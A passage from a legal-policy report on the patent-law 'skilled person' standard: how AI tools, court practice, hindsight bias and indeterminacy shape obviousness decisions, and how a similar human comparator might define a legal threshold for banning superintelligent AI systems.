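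An AI product can also change quickly. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of a set of 500 prime numbers in March 2023, but only 2.4% in June. Since every number in the set was prime, the model may have just switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime". Even so, an examiner using the June version would have got almost the opposite evidence from one using the March version.

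Haque and colleagues would treat an invention as non-obvious if the examiner could not easily reproduce it with a model of the time. That seems too generous to applicants, because a chatbot may fail to produce a solution that any mechanic would see, and such an invention should still count as obvious. Success in reproducing the invention is more useful evidence than failure, provided that the examiner's question did not give the answer away.

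### Which model, and whose?

Most of these designs assume that a tribunal can determine which AI a typical practitioner had. John Villasenor argues that the most advanced tools should not set the standard, because they are often very expensive and only a few inventors can use them. A small workshop could lose a patent because its invention was obvious to someone with a model the workshop could not afford. This is a strong objection to Gurgula's proposal, but it matters less for Romm and Schellekens, who would not count a tool until its use was normal.

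Ni replies that an expensive technique can still be routine, as in *Pfizer v. Apotex*. But a technique is routine only if people in the field use it, and Villasenor is concerned about tools that most of them cannot use.

Abbott proposes to handle uneven adoption of AI by defining fields narrowly, for instance by the patent office's subclasses. AI might then raise the level of skill for finding new uses for old drugs, where machines are good at spotting patterns in large datasets, but not for finding new drug targets. This works when adoption differs between specialties, but not when two companies in the same specialty have very different budgets.

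An average model is also harder to identify than average laboratory equipment. Ni explains that a small change to a model's settings, or a little extra training data, can greatly change its performance. Under *KSR* and *AliveCor*, the skilled person can adapt known methods, so a tribunal might have to decide both which model an ordinary chemist would have used and how the chemist would have adjusted it. Two expert witnesses could each make modest changes to the same published model and get very different results.

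Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, though developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. Haque and colleagues write that at zero, a model gives only its most likely answer. But an engineer who dislikes a chatbot's first suggestion can ask for more, so a test run at zero would leave out ideas that an ordinary user might have seen.

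### One invention, three tribunals

The bicycle lamp from earlier in the report shows how much the choice of design can matter. Suppose passing headlights keep switching the lamp off, and a company solves this by adding an ultraviolet sensor. Daylight contains ultraviolet and LED headlights give off almost none, so the sensor can distinguish them. The company applies for a patent in March 2025. A greenhouse controller already used ultraviolet to distinguish sunlight from artificial light, but no lamp designer had noticed. The survey and test results below are invented.

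Under Romm and Schellekens's approach, the tribunal asks whether lamp designers normally used AI by March 2025. A survey shows that 35% of them used a chatbot for design problems. The tribunal decides this is too few, so the skilled person works without one. An ordinary lamp designer had no particular reason to read about greenhouses, so the company gets its patent. But if the survey had covered only large manufacturers, the figure would have been 70%. The tribunal would then have given the skilled person a chatbot and had to estimate what the chatbot would have suggested.

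Gurgula's approach leads to a different result. The best model for this problem was a specialist optics system that two carmakers rented for a very high fee. Experts agree that it would have proposed an ultraviolet sensor within minutes, so the tribunal finds the invention obvious. The company's best reply is that a system with only two customers was not "available".

Under Haque and colleagues' approach, an examiner opens a stored copy of a popular chatbot from February 2025 and asks how to keep passing cars from switching off a bicycle lamp. In 20 attempts, the chatbot suggests a time delay 18 times and an ultraviolet sensor twice. The examiner then asks how a sensor could distinguish daylight from LED headlights, and the chatbot suggests the ultraviolet sensor 15 times.

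Both questions are simple, as the proposal requires. But the wording of the second gives away that the solution lies in a difference between the two kinds of light, which may have been the company's main insight. The examiner knows how the lamp works and could easily choose that wording without realizing this.

### Too much obvious, or too little?

Most writers on the subject worry that AI will make too much obvious. The patent attorneys Susan Tull and Paula Miller, whom Ni quotes, suggest that AI could make a solution obvious even when a human would have too many possibilities to work through. Drug companies might then abandon promising molecules, because without a patent they could not expect to recover the cost of clinical trials.

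Ni argues that the error can also run in the opposite direction, because drug companies use private AI while the skilled person has only public AI. The companies rarely publish their models' settings or training data, and their contracts with AI suppliers usually forbid disclosure. If a company's private model ranks a molecule first and the best public model ranks it 40,000th, the molecule will look like a remarkable discovery to the skilled person even though the company's chemists found it routinely.

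Leaving AI out of the test entirely would make this error worse. Ni is particularly concerned about "continuation" patents, which let a US patent owner add new claims based on an earlier application while keeping that application's date. AI makes it easier to search a patented drug's close chemical relatives and claim minor variations. If the skilled person has no AI, more of those variations will look inventive, and the owner may be able to keep cheaper competitors away.

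Abbott and Ni mainly disagree here about private data. Abbott expects it to be the most likely source of patentable inventions once AI is common. Haque and colleagues similarly think that training a model on specialized, proprietary data can help make its output non-obvious. Ni objects that rewarding secret data would encourage companies to share less of it and would favor the large drug makers that already have the most. The reward serves its purpose if a company spent heavily to collect the data in the hope of a patent, but the public gets much less in return for a patent if the data built up over decades of ordinary business.

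### Replacing the skilled person

Because neither error is easy to correct, some scholars would rather rely on other evidence. Yuan Hao would give credit for identifying a problem that nobody had recognized. Ni replies that AI can help find problems as well as solve them, and cites a 2025 Federal Circuit ruling that solving a previously unknown problem does not by itself make an invention non-obvious. Daniele Fabris would put more weight on long-felt need, a secondary consideration that juries tend to find persuasive when it concerns health. But long-felt need, like the failure of others, is weak evidence once a new AI system lets several competitors meet the need at about the same time.

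Ni proposes replacing obviousness with a standard called "inventive commercial viability", which combines technical inventiveness with commercial prospects. The US Food and Drug Administration would assess the technical side of AI-designed drugs, and the patent office would make the final decision.

In 2018, Written Description had already given a reason for this kind of change. Many promising drug candidates are obvious because experts can easily think of them, yet companies still need patents to pay for the trials. Ni cites a study that estimates the cost of developing a new drug at between $314 million and $4.46 billion. According to the industry association PhRMA, only 12% of candidates that enter clinical trials win US approval. Giving the skilled person better AI cannot solve this problem, because it changes only how easily someone could have thought of the drug.

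The blog therefore favors asking more openly whether the public would have got the invention without a patent. That question covers the cost of testing as well as the difficulty of the idea, and it does not require an average AI. But a tribunal would also have to guess what companies would have done under a different law. Ni's standard is narrower because it relies on a regulator that already evaluates drugs, and bicycle lamps have no such regulator.

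## Does the skilled person decide cases, and are the decisions consistent?

In *Daiichi*, the ear-drop case, the appeal judges redefined the skilled person and held the patent invalid. Few outcomes depend so clearly on the definition. US judges usually say little about who the skilled person is, and litigants seldom argue about it. Litigants disagree far more about what that person would have found obvious, so agreeing on a definition leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

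### What the opinions contain

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen carried out the first comprehensive study of how US courts use the skilled person. In early 2021 they searched a large public database for opinions that contained the word "patent" and a phrase such as "ordinary skill", and found 7,053. Trained readers read a random sample of 690, and software counted phrases in the larger set. As a check, two people read each of 200 opinions, and their answers matched about 90% of the time. More than half of the sampled opinions used the skilled person to judge obviousness, and a quarter did so to interpret a patent's claims.

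The readers also graded how much reasoning judges gave. Of 500 opinions, 318 contained at least one ruling about the skilled person, usually with little or no reasoning or evidence. In a 1965 case about interferon, for example, the judges were "more than satisfied" that a skilled person could follow the patent's instructions, but did not describe that person. Only 12% of trial court opinions and 6% of appeal opinions gave even moderate support for such a ruling, and at most 3% of either gave thorough support. One thorough opinion described the skilled person as an electrical engineer with a degree and several years' experience of the relevant circuits, then cited expert testimony that the combination in dispute would not have worked.

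Judges also rarely used the Federal Circuit's list of factors for setting the level of skill. The most common factor, the type of problem that arises in the field, appeared in just over 4% of the opinions that ruled on the skilled person. For 580 opinions, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen measured how unusual each patent's combination of technical fields was. Judges wrote no more about the skilled person when a patent joined distant fields, even though a tribunal might then have to choose between two quite different kinds of specialist.

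Parties and judges seldom argue about the skilled person on appeal either. The researchers found briefs for 101 of the appeals. Most mentioned the skilled person, but usually just to recite a rule. Only twelve briefs, in eleven cases, argued about how the trial court had treated the skilled person. Of 65 dissents that mentioned the skilled person, twelve discussed who the person was or which legal standard applied. In one dissent, a judge complained that nobody had explained why someone designing a better hairbrush would look at toothbrushes.

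Appeal courts nearly always accepted the trial court's description of the skilled person. They reversed its factual findings about the person in 4.5% of the appeals that ruled on the subject, and its legal definition in under 1%. They reversed more often, 16% of the time, on how the person would behave, such as whether they would combine two documents. An earlier count of Federal Circuit decisions from 2000 to 2007 found an average reversal rate of 18% for issues other than the meaning of claims, and just under 10% for the issue with the lowest rate. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's claim that the reversal rate is lower for the skilled person than for any other issue is therefore true of who the person is, but the 16% rate for how the person would behave is close to the average.

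They also checked whether three Supreme Court rulings had made judges pay more attention to the skilled person. In the five years after *KSR*, the car pedal case, references to the skilled person rose from 1.45 to 1.68 per thousand words, about 16%. *Nautilus* (2014), on how clear claims must be, and *Teva* (2015), on how far appeal judges must defer to findings about the meaning of claims, had no measurable effect. The counts are a rough measure of attention, since they only moderately matched the readers' grades (the correlation was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match).

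Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen conclude that the skilled person plays a surprisingly small role in decisions, and offer two explanations. One is that courts have never settled whether this person should resemble real workers or serve a policy goal. The other is that the law assumes inventors have something ordinary workers lack, but no measurement separates the two in biotechnology, where most workers have doctorates and could plausibly invent something. Judges therefore tend to list the person's qualifications and then use their own common sense to decide what such a person would have done.

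Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's other explanation is that courts give one imaginary person several jobs. Whether an invention was obvious depends on researchers. Arguably, whether a patent explains enough depends on people who want to use the invention, and what its claims mean depends on people who read patents. Over a third of the sampled opinions used the skilled person for more than one legal question, but none that dealt with both obviousness and the adequacy of the explanation explicitly distinguished the two roles. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would create a separate person for each job. For obviousness, they have argued for choosing the research community that was most likely to make the invention, even if the inventor belonged to a different one.

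### Does silence mean neglect?

A written opinion is an incomplete record of a decision. Juries give no reasons, and many disputes settle before anyone writes an opinion. Even a judge who thinks hard about the skilled person may write little. Holbrook and Janis (2024), in *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA*, imagine a judge who sifts a great deal of conflicting evidence on the question and then reports the answer in a sentence or two. A reader grading that opinion would probably mark it as shallow.

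Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, suggests that the silence may come from the parties. They often agree on how to define the skilled person, or tell the court that their different definitions lead to the same result. Courts limit the length of briefs and trials, so lawyers have to choose which arguments to make. A challenger in a trial court must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, and an earlier article that describes nearly the same device is stronger evidence than an argument about the skilled person's education.

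Golden also doubts that a more precise definition would help much. Suppose a court decides that the skilled person has a degree in mechanical engineering and four years' experience designing tractor-drawn plows. A judge who has never designed a plow still does not know what such a person would find easy. The judge has to learn that from documents and expert witnesses, and may well trust the expert whose account fits the documents better.

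The briefs support Golden's explanation, because parties who thought the definition could win them the case would presumably have argued about it more often. If anything, the briefs also suggest that litigants agree with Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen about how much the skilled person matters. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If judges are neglecting an important question, appeal courts could require fuller reasons. But if the definition tells a judge little about what is obvious, fuller reasons about it would lengthen opinions and do little to improve decisions.

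Holbrook and Janis question the method but share the concern. Their main example is *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a patent explained enough. Amgen had claimed every antibody that attaches to certain parts of a particular protein and stops it from interfering with the removal of cholesterol from the blood. There might be millions of these, and the patent gave the structures of 26, along with two methods for finding more. Whether this was enough depended largely on how much work an ordinary antibody researcher would need to find the others. The court held the claims invalid, relying heavily on its old cases about the telegraph, the light bulb and wood glue. Holbrook and Janis object that the court never established who this researcher was, or whether making and testing large numbers of antibodies was routine in the field.

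They disagree with Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen about using several skilled persons, and doubt that a jury could keep track of the differences between them. They would prefer the patent office to develop the concept, since it sees every application first and has technical staff. Its appeal board has already examined closely who the skilled person is in at least one dispute, *Axonics v. Medtronic* (2021), although its views would not bind the courts.

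### Can people ignore what they know?

Whoever decides a patent case must imagine not knowing the invention. Psychologists usually test for hindsight bias by comparing the judgments of people who know how a situation turned out with the judgments of people who don't. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) reported an experiment on this bias in decisions about obviousness, and argued that the bias makes those decisions irrational. From the experiment and earlier research, Mandel concluded that jurors were as prone to the bias when they decided together as when they decided alone, and that judges were no less prone to it than jurors.

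Patent examiners resisted hindsight slightly better than jurors, by 0.2 standard deviations. If this ability follows a bell curve, the average examiner would do better than about 58% of jurors, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Judges may do no better than jurors because they get so little practice. According to testimony to Congress, the average federal trial judge hears one patent trial every seven years.

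While *KSR* was before the Supreme Court, Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* reported further experiments on how people decide obviousness under the legal tests then in force. The Federal Circuit had defended its strict test for combining earlier inventions as protection against hindsight. The justices rejected the strict version. Mandel replied in *Another Missed Opportunity* that they had misunderstood the problem and that decisions would remain biased by hindsight. He describes this bias as unconscious and inevitable. If that is right, telling jurors to disregard what they know is unlikely to be enough, because they cannot tell how much it affects their judgment.

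In *Not So Obvious After All*, Lunney and Johnson criticize patent law's fear of hindsight and examine Mandel's work. One reason for caution is that later knowledge can also be legitimate evidence. If five companies found the same solution within a month, a judge who learns this has good reason to consider the solution more obvious. It is hard to separate such evidence from the feeling that a familiar idea must have been easy.

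Hindsight is a special case of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In one experiment, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognize half of them, but the listeners recognized only 3%. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and could not imagine how the taps sounded without it. Judging obviousness is harder still, because judges must set aside their knowledge of the invention while imagining expertise they never had.

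### Three sources of indeterminacy

Hindsight pushes decisions in one direction, but Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008) is mainly about decisions that vary in both directions. Mandel argues that the obviousness standard is indeterminate, meaning that competent decision-makers can reach opposite results on the same facts, and attributes this to three causes.

The courts have never stated how large an advance an inventor must make, even though the Supreme Court has issued eight opinions on obviousness since 1952. In 1976, the Court held that the gap between the invention and the prior art was "simply not so great" as to make the invention non-obvious, but did not explain what gap would have been great enough. In *KSR*, the Court gave more guidance on when people would combine known parts, but did not set a minimum advance either.

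It is also unclear who the skilled person is. In *Graham*, the plow case, the skilled person could have been a farmer who used plows or an experienced engineer in John Deere's research laboratory, and Mandel points out that the usual list of factors does not determine which. Courts have not settled how much time and money the skilled person has, either. An invention that would not occur to anyone at once might be almost certain to emerge from a year's work with a budget of several million dollars.

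Mandel sees *Daiichi* as an example of courts filling this gap badly, because the appeal judges ruled out a family doctor for being unable to develop the drops. A court that always raises the level of skill until the person could have made the invention will find nearly everything obvious. Other evidence in *Daiichi* supported choosing a specialist, but any judge who already knows what the inventor achieved would be tempted to reason in this circular way.

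The third cause is that laypeople have to judge as if they were experts. When two experts give plausible but opposite accounts of what an ordinary chemist would have tried, the judge needs to know some chemistry to decide which to believe. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court compared the difficulty to that of deciding negligence. Mandel considers the comparison misleading. In a negligence case, most jurors have driven and can imagine how a careful person would drive. They can also look at industry custom, or ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. They have nothing comparable for deciding how inventive an antibody is.

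Most critics complain that tribunals are too lenient, not that their decisions are random, which may seem odd if the standard is so indeterminate. Mandel explains that many cases are easy and that nobody can prove a decision wrong in the hard ones. People also tend to be overconfident in their own judgment and to assume that others share it.

### Why scattered errors produce too many patents

Mandel uses a simple mathematical model to argue that the errors of tribunals that are too strict and those that are too lenient do not cancel out. The model assumes that small advances are common and large ones rare, so a graph of the number of inventions against the size of the advance slopes downward. The legal threshold lies somewhere on that slope. If the standard were perfectly clear, every invention above the threshold would get a patent and none below it would. When the standard is indeterminate,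 inventions near the threshold, on either side, could be granted or refused a patent.

The model also assumes that an invention slightly below the threshold is as likely to be wrongly granted a patent as one equally far above it is to be wrongly refused. Since more inventions fall just below the threshold than just above it, wrongly granted patents outnumber wrongly refused ones.

Suppose inventors in some field make 1,850 inventions a year and apply for a patent on every one. The numbers below are hypothetical, chosen to fit the model's assumptions. The legal threshold falls between the third and fourth rows.

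| Size of advance | Inventions | Chance of a patent | Patents granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| small | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| just below the threshold | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| just above the threshold | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| large | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| very large | 50 | 100% | 50 |

A perfect tribunal would grant 250 patents, one for each invention in the last three rows. This tribunal grants 346, because it wrongly grants 160 and wrongly refuses 64. Almost half of the patents it issues are therefore for obvious inventions, even though it is not biased toward either side.

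More indeterminacy makes this worse. If the chances in the table were 10%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 90%, the tribunal would grant 477 patents, 310 of them for obvious inventions. Most of the increase comes from the trivial group, which is so large that even a 10% error rate produces 100 wrongly granted patents.

Mandel therefore thinks critics who want a stricter standard may have misdiagnosed the problem. If the tribunal became stricter, so that each group in the table had the chance of a patent that the group above it has now, it would grant only 176 patents. Wrong grants would fall from 160 to 40, but wrong refusals would rise from 64 to 114. A clearer standard could reduce both kinds of error.

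Indeterminacy also affects which inventions people try to patent. In the model, inventors apply when the value of a patent multiplied by the chance of getting it exceeds the cost of applying. Suppose an application costs $15,000. A company with a small, obvious improvement has a 20% chance of a patent worth $100,000, so its application is worth $20,000 on average and it applies. Another company has made a real but less valuable advance, just above the threshold. It has a 60% chance of a patent worth $20,000, so its application is worth only $12,000 on average and it does not apply. Under a clear standard, the second company would apply and the first would not.

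Mandel expects this to reinforce itself. Inventors see the weak patents that others obtain but often don't see the applications that failed, so they apply for even weaker patents. Competitors also become more willing to challenge good patents and less willing to challenge bad ones, because the outcome is uncertain in both cases. Research shifts toward small improvements, which are cheap to make and now have some chance of being patented.

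The model assumes the shapes of its curves without measurements to support them. Mandel considers it logical that larger advances are rarer, but concedes that nobody knows the exact relationship. Mandel also concedes that the total number of grants might not be too high if the curve bent the other way near the threshold. This second concession seems unnecessary, because if errors are symmetrical and smaller advances always outnumber larger ones, wrong grants must exceed wrong refusals however the curve bends.

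Symmetry is the weaker assumption, and Mandel's own work on hindsight gives reason to doubt it. A tribunal influenced by hindsight finds too many inventions obvious, like the stricter tribunal above, which granted 176 patents when it should have granted 250. Mandel suggests that any imbalance probably runs toward leniency, because so many critics complain of bad patents. Examiners have little time for each application and hear only from the applicant, and these conditions may well outweigh hindsight at the patent office. Leniency is less likely to prevail in court, where a challenger has every reason to make the invention look easy. The model therefore gives good reason to expect many errors of both kinds, but it cannot establish that the United States grants too many patents overall.

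### Outcomes since *KSR*

If the skilled person's abilities decided cases, results should have changed after *KSR* gave that person ordinary creativity, and they did. In *Cycles of Obviousness*, Holte and Sichelman (2019) compared decisions from before and after *KSR* and found a substantial increase in rulings of obviousness, along with a major change in the legal reasoning behind them. The change was greater in the trial courts than at the Federal Circuit.

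But judges did not reach that result by describing the skilled person more fully. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen report from the same study that only 3% of opinions before 2007 relied on "common sense" to decide obviousness, compared with 20% in the trial courts and 21% at the Federal Circuit afterward. References to the skilled person rose by only about 16% over a similar period. The common sense is supposed to belong to the skilled person, but when an opinion barely describes that person, it is hard to tell their common sense from the judge's.

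The rise in findings of obviousness is an imperfect measure of how much the law changed. Once challengers had better arguments, they probably attacked patents they would earlier have left alone, while some owners of weak patents avoided court. These effects work in opposite directions, and it is unclear which was larger.

A change over time also does not show whether two tribunals would agree on the same case today. Mandel later tested this directly with decisions by the patent office and the federal courts since the filing-date rule took effect in 2013. Decision-makers in similar positions reached different conclusions about the same inventions strikingly often. Those with technical training were apparently no better at judging from the skilled person's perspective, though they may have been slightly less prone to hindsight bias.

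The finding about training is surprising, since one of Mandel's three causes is that laypeople have to judge as experts. Perhaps a trained chemist who becomes a judge knows too much about chemistry in general and too little about the relevant specialty in the relevant year. Or perhaps expertise cannot make up for the missing threshold, since two excellent chemists could agree on how hard a molecule was to find and still disagree about whether that was hard enough.

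The high disagreement in Mandel's data is compatible with the low reversal rates that Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found. Appeal judges seldom reverse a description of the skilled person, partly because they must defer to findings of fact and partly because the parties seldom contest it. The disagreement is mostly about what this person would have done, and whether that makes the invention obvious. The tribunals that reached opposite results on AliveCor's heart-monitor patents also disagreed about this, although they had different evidence too.

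Disagreement is probably less common across all patents than among contested ones, because a second decision-maker usually considers an invention only when someone thinks the first decision was wrong and worth contesting. Most patents are never contested, and many of those would be easy to judge. But people most need the standard to be predictable in contested cases.

### Is the flexibility worth it?

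The main defense of such an open standard is that it lets the law follow technology without new statutes. A detailed rule written in 1952 would not have helped courts decide cases about DNA. *Amgen* also shows the risk of judges reasoning from old cases instead of current practice, since what was difficult for a light bulb maker in the 1890s is a poor guide to what is difficult for an antibody laboratory today. Greater certainty can also make decisions less accurate. The Federal Circuit's strict test produced clearer answers than *KSR* does, but Mandel accepts that a clear test is bad if it leads to wrong results.

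The history of the standard weakens this defense. Mandel recounts that critics in the 1960s complained that patents were too easy to get. By the 1970s they complained that courts were striking down too many, and in 1982 Congress created the Federal Circuit, partly in response. By the early 2000s the complaint was again that patents were too easy to get, and *KSR* followed in 2007. The ability of ordinary engineers did not fall in 1982 and rise again in 2007 to match these shifts. An open standard can follow changes in opinion about patents as easily as changes in technology.

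Holbrook and Janis add that even following technology has drawbacks. If the skilled person only mirrored current workers, the law would never settle, and feedback loops might arise. They give no example, but a loop could start if courts treated a new technique as ordinary as soon as a few companies adopted it. Other companies might then avoid or conceal the technique to protect their patents, which would make the evidence of what is ordinary less reliable.

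Mandel's proposals would keep much of the flexibility. One is to ask which part of making the invention was difficult. For the Post-it note, it was thinking of the idea, because putting a weak glue on paper is easy. For an HIV vaccine, the idea is obvious, but finding any way to make one is difficult. For Edison's light bulb, it was finding a filament that lasted among many possible ones, and he tested more than 6,000 plant species before settling on bamboo. A tribunal that first identified the difficult step would know which evidence to look at. In *Deuel*, where the goal and the cloning method were both known, the court would have had to explain what was left for the inventors to contribute.

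Mandel would also base the standard on how likely a skilled person working on the problem was to arrive at the invention. Legislators could go further and set a figure, for example by calling an invention obvious if an ordinary team had a better than even chance of finding it within six months using the field's normal tools. As tools improved, the chance would rise and more inventions would become obvious, without any change to the statute.

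The need to keep up with technology therefore justifies leaving the skilled person's tools and knowledge open, but not leaving the size of the required advance unstated. Stating a figure for that advance would still remove only one of Mandel's three causes of indeterminacy. Tribunals would have to decide whose chances of making the invention to estimate, and to choose between experts who put those chances at 30% and 70%. Hindsight would probably raise their estimates too, because they would already know that someone had made the invention.

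## What changes when the comparator marks a superintelligence threshold?

An invention can be patented if it goes beyond what the skilled person would have found obvious, whereas a superintelligence ban makes a system illegal if it exceeds the human comparator. How the skilled person would work in AI law can only be inferred, although a few company policies already contain similar rules.

### A more capable human narrows the ban

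The Federal Circuit explained how the level of skill affects patents in *Innovention Toys v. MGA Entertainment* (2011), a dispute over a chess-like board game that uses a laser. MGA, which sold a similar game, argued that Innovention's was obvious because published articles had described an electronic version and an earlier patent had described a physical laser game. Because MGA had offered no evidence of a higher level of skill, the trial judge considered only what a layperson would have found obvious and ruled for Innovention. The Federal Circuit sent the case back. It said that a low level of skill generally favors the patent's owner and a high level favors the challenger, so fewer inventions can be patented when the skilled person is assumed to be more able.

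Under a ban on superintelligence, a more capable human comparator means fewer illegal systems. A system that scores 70 on an agreed set of tasks is superintelligent, and therefore illegal, if the comparator scores 60, but it is legal if the comparator scores 75. Raising the comparator's level thus loosens the ban for developers, whereas in patent law it makes patents harder to obtain. Abbott predicted that a sufficiently capable comparator would make every invention obvious. Under a ban, the same comparator would make every system legal.

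AI developers would therefore argue for a brilliant human with excellent tools, as patent challengers do, and the enforcement agency would argue for a less capable one. A patent owner who understates the skilled person's ability risks a finding that the patent explains too little. A developer would face no similar risk if it exaggerated human ability, though its own advertising might restrain it. Innovention had told the trial court that a mechanical engineer with a doctorate and two engineering students needed a year and a half to finish the game. The Federal Circuit used this against the company, as evidence that ordinary skill in the field was above a layperson's. If a developer had advertised its model as better than expert teams, those advertisements could be used against it in the same way.

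A regulator could also use a shortcut from *Innovention Toys*. Under that case, an error about the level of skill matters only if it affects the result, because whatever is obvious to a layperson is also obvious to anyone more skilled. Similarly, a system that cannot outperform a layperson is not superintelligent whichever human is chosen, and one that outperforms the best experts using the best earlier tools would also outperform any less capable comparator. The regulator would have to choose a human only for systems in between. But the shortcut works only if the possible comparators can be ranked, and a chemist who is better than a layperson at chemistry may be no better at negotiating a lease.

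### Real people or a legal construct?

A human comparator who knew all the prior art, as the skilled person is presumed to, would have read every public document in every field and would be very hard to outperform. Patent law uses this fiction to protect the public's access to published knowledge. That reason doesn't apply to a ban on superintelligence, so the ban should probably not adopt the fiction.

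The "ordinary" skill standard does not carry over easily either, because patent law uses it to deny patents on routine work. If a ban is meant to prevent systems that nobody can control, the relevant people are those who would have to control them, and they may have far more than ordinary skill.

Courts have moved toward a more realistic comparator. In *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions*, Durie and Lemley (2008) argue that *KSR* made obviousness less of a legal construct and gave more weight to what scientists would actually think and do, a change they welcome in principle. A regulator could go much further by testing real people instead of imagining them. For example, it could recruit 50 chemists, give them the same tasks as the system, and record their scores.

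Patent law would still help in deciding whom to recruit for the comparison. Ni cites a 2021 decision in which the patent office's appeal board treated three sets of qualifications in drug development as equivalent: a doctorate with two years' experience, a master's degree with five, or a bachelor's degree with seven. A description like this is enough to recruit from if it also states which tools the chemists may use.

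### Can the human use the system under test?

Tools create a logical problem that can be written in a line. Let *S* be the system's score on the agreed tasks, and let *H(T)* be the score of a person who may use any tool in the set *T*. A ban on systems that exceed humans applies when

*S* > *H(T)*.

If *T* includes the system itself, the person can give it each task and submit its answers. *H(T)* is then at least as large as *S*, so the condition for the ban can never be met. The scores below are invented and assume that the system scores 72.

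| Who does the tasks | Score | Does the system exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| a person without AI | 40 | yes, by 32 |
| a person with earlier AI tools | 62 | yes, by 10 |
| a person with the system itself | 74 | no |

In the last row, the person adds two points by catching a few of the system's mistakes. Improving the system wouldn't put it ahead of the person, because if it scored 720, a person using it could score at least 720 too.

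The argument assumes that people use the system sensibly. Someone who kept overruling its correct answers might score only 68, four points below the system, but that gap would come from poor judgment, and a more careful user would close it. Speed may be another exception, because a person who hands tasks to the system manually cannot keep up with one that completes thousands an hour. Letting the person automate the handover would largely remove that difference.

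The wording "match or exceed", from Sanders and Casar's summary, leads to a different result. A person who adds nothing to the system's answers scores exactly 72, so the system matches the human and is illegal. If the person can add two points, the system falls short and is legal. A system would therefore cross the threshold once people could no longer improve its answers. This test is coherent, but it could permit a system far more capable than any unaided person, as long as someone could still correct an occasional mistake.

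Patent law would be circular in the same way if an invention counted as prior art against itself, because every invention is obvious to someone who has just read a description of it. Patent law prevents this by comparing the invention only with what was known before its filing date.

### A filing date for AI systems

A rule modeled on the filing date would let the human comparator use only tools that were public before the system existed. The comparator could not use the system under test, so the circularity would disappear. In the example, the comparator would score 62, ten points below the system.

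"Public" could have roughly its patent law meaning. Ni explains that a document does not count as prior art if its holder could reasonably expect it to stay confidential. By analogy, a model that a company used only internally or shared with a few partners under a secrecy agreement would not raise the comparator.

The threshold would still rise with each generation of AI. In the next set of invented scores, a person without AI always scores 40, and a person with an AI system always scores two points more than that system alone.

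| Year of release | System's score | Person with the previous system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 2027 | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| 2028 | 84 | 74 | 10 |
| 2029 | 96 | 86 | 10 |

A law against every system that exceeds the comparator would stop this sequence in 2026. Suppose the law instead bans only systems that outperform the human "significantly", which the regulator interprets as by more than 15 points. All four systems are then legal, even though the last scores more than twice as much as a person without AI. But if the company had released nothing between 2026 and 2029, the regulator would have compared the 2029 system with a person scoring 62. The same system would then have been illegal, because the gap would have been 34 points.

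This rule therefore limits how much more capable systems can become from one public release to the next, but not how capable they eventually become. It would also reward companies for releasing intermediate models or splitting one large improvement into several small updates.

A rule like the one for continuation patents could prevent the last of these. A continuation's new claims keep the date of the earlier application. If an updated model likewise kept the date of its original version, the original would not count among the comparator's tools. The law would need to define when a model is an update rather than a new model. A patent examiner can compare the new claims with the text of the earlier application, but there is no equally clear test for a model that its developer has retrained, enlarged and connected to new software.

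The law would also have to specify which date applies. A patent application has a filing date on record, but a model has separate dates for when training began, when it ended and when the public got access. A ban on development favors the date training began, because any later date would come after the prohibited act. That date is also the strictest choice, since it gives the comparator the fewest tools.

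A legislature could avoid the rising threshold by using the same comparator date for every system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California and EU law, uses a fixed date in one of its risk tiers. That tier covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's effect on the company's researchers with their "2024 baseline". If a person with 2021 tools scored 44 in the example, the 2026 system would exceed that score by 16 points and the 2029 system by 52.

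OpenAI does not always specify what tools the humans in its comparisons have. In its newer framework, the highest tier for loss of control covers models superior to "the most expert humans" in executing most complex projects. This tier most resembles a superintelligence threshold, but its description does not specify the humans' tools or a date for the comparison.

Patent law uses a moving date for assessing the human comparator to spare the public needless patents. That reason does not apply to a ban, so patent law cannot settle whether the date should move for a ban on superintelligence. A moving date makes sense if the danger comes from the gap between a system and the people overseeing it, because better tools would help them keep up. This argument is weaker if those tools are AI systems that share the new system's faults. A fixed date fits better if the danger comes from what a system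 can do regardless of its overseers' abilities.

A fixed date also becomes harder to reconstruct as time passes, a problem patent tribunals know well. By 2040, most professionals under 40 will never have done their jobs with only the tools of 2021, and older ones may be out of practice. A regulator could record human scores in advance and archive the tools. But developers might train their models on the recorded tasks, and new tasks would need new human scores.

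### Mathematicians with and without AI

The choice of tools matters if AI greatly improves experts' work, as it now appears to do in mathematics. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) announced three results on November 20. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, "with heavy AI assistance", had proved that the Euler equations, which describe an idealized fluid without friction, can develop a singularity without any outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the same for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. Quanta Magazine explains that at such a singularity, an infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast.

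According to Tao, the Navier-Stokes proof follows one of the routes that experts had expected. It builds an approximate solution by computer and then proves that an exact one exists. The obstacle was carrying out this plan, which two mathematicians did with AI. If the human comparator were a specialist in these equations, the standard would probably be quite different depending on whether the specialist could use AI.

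This is one case without a control group, and nobody knows what the pair would have achieved unaided in the same time. Because they are also not ordinary mathematicians, the case is better evidence about the best human performance than about the median practitioner who would be the comparator under patent law.

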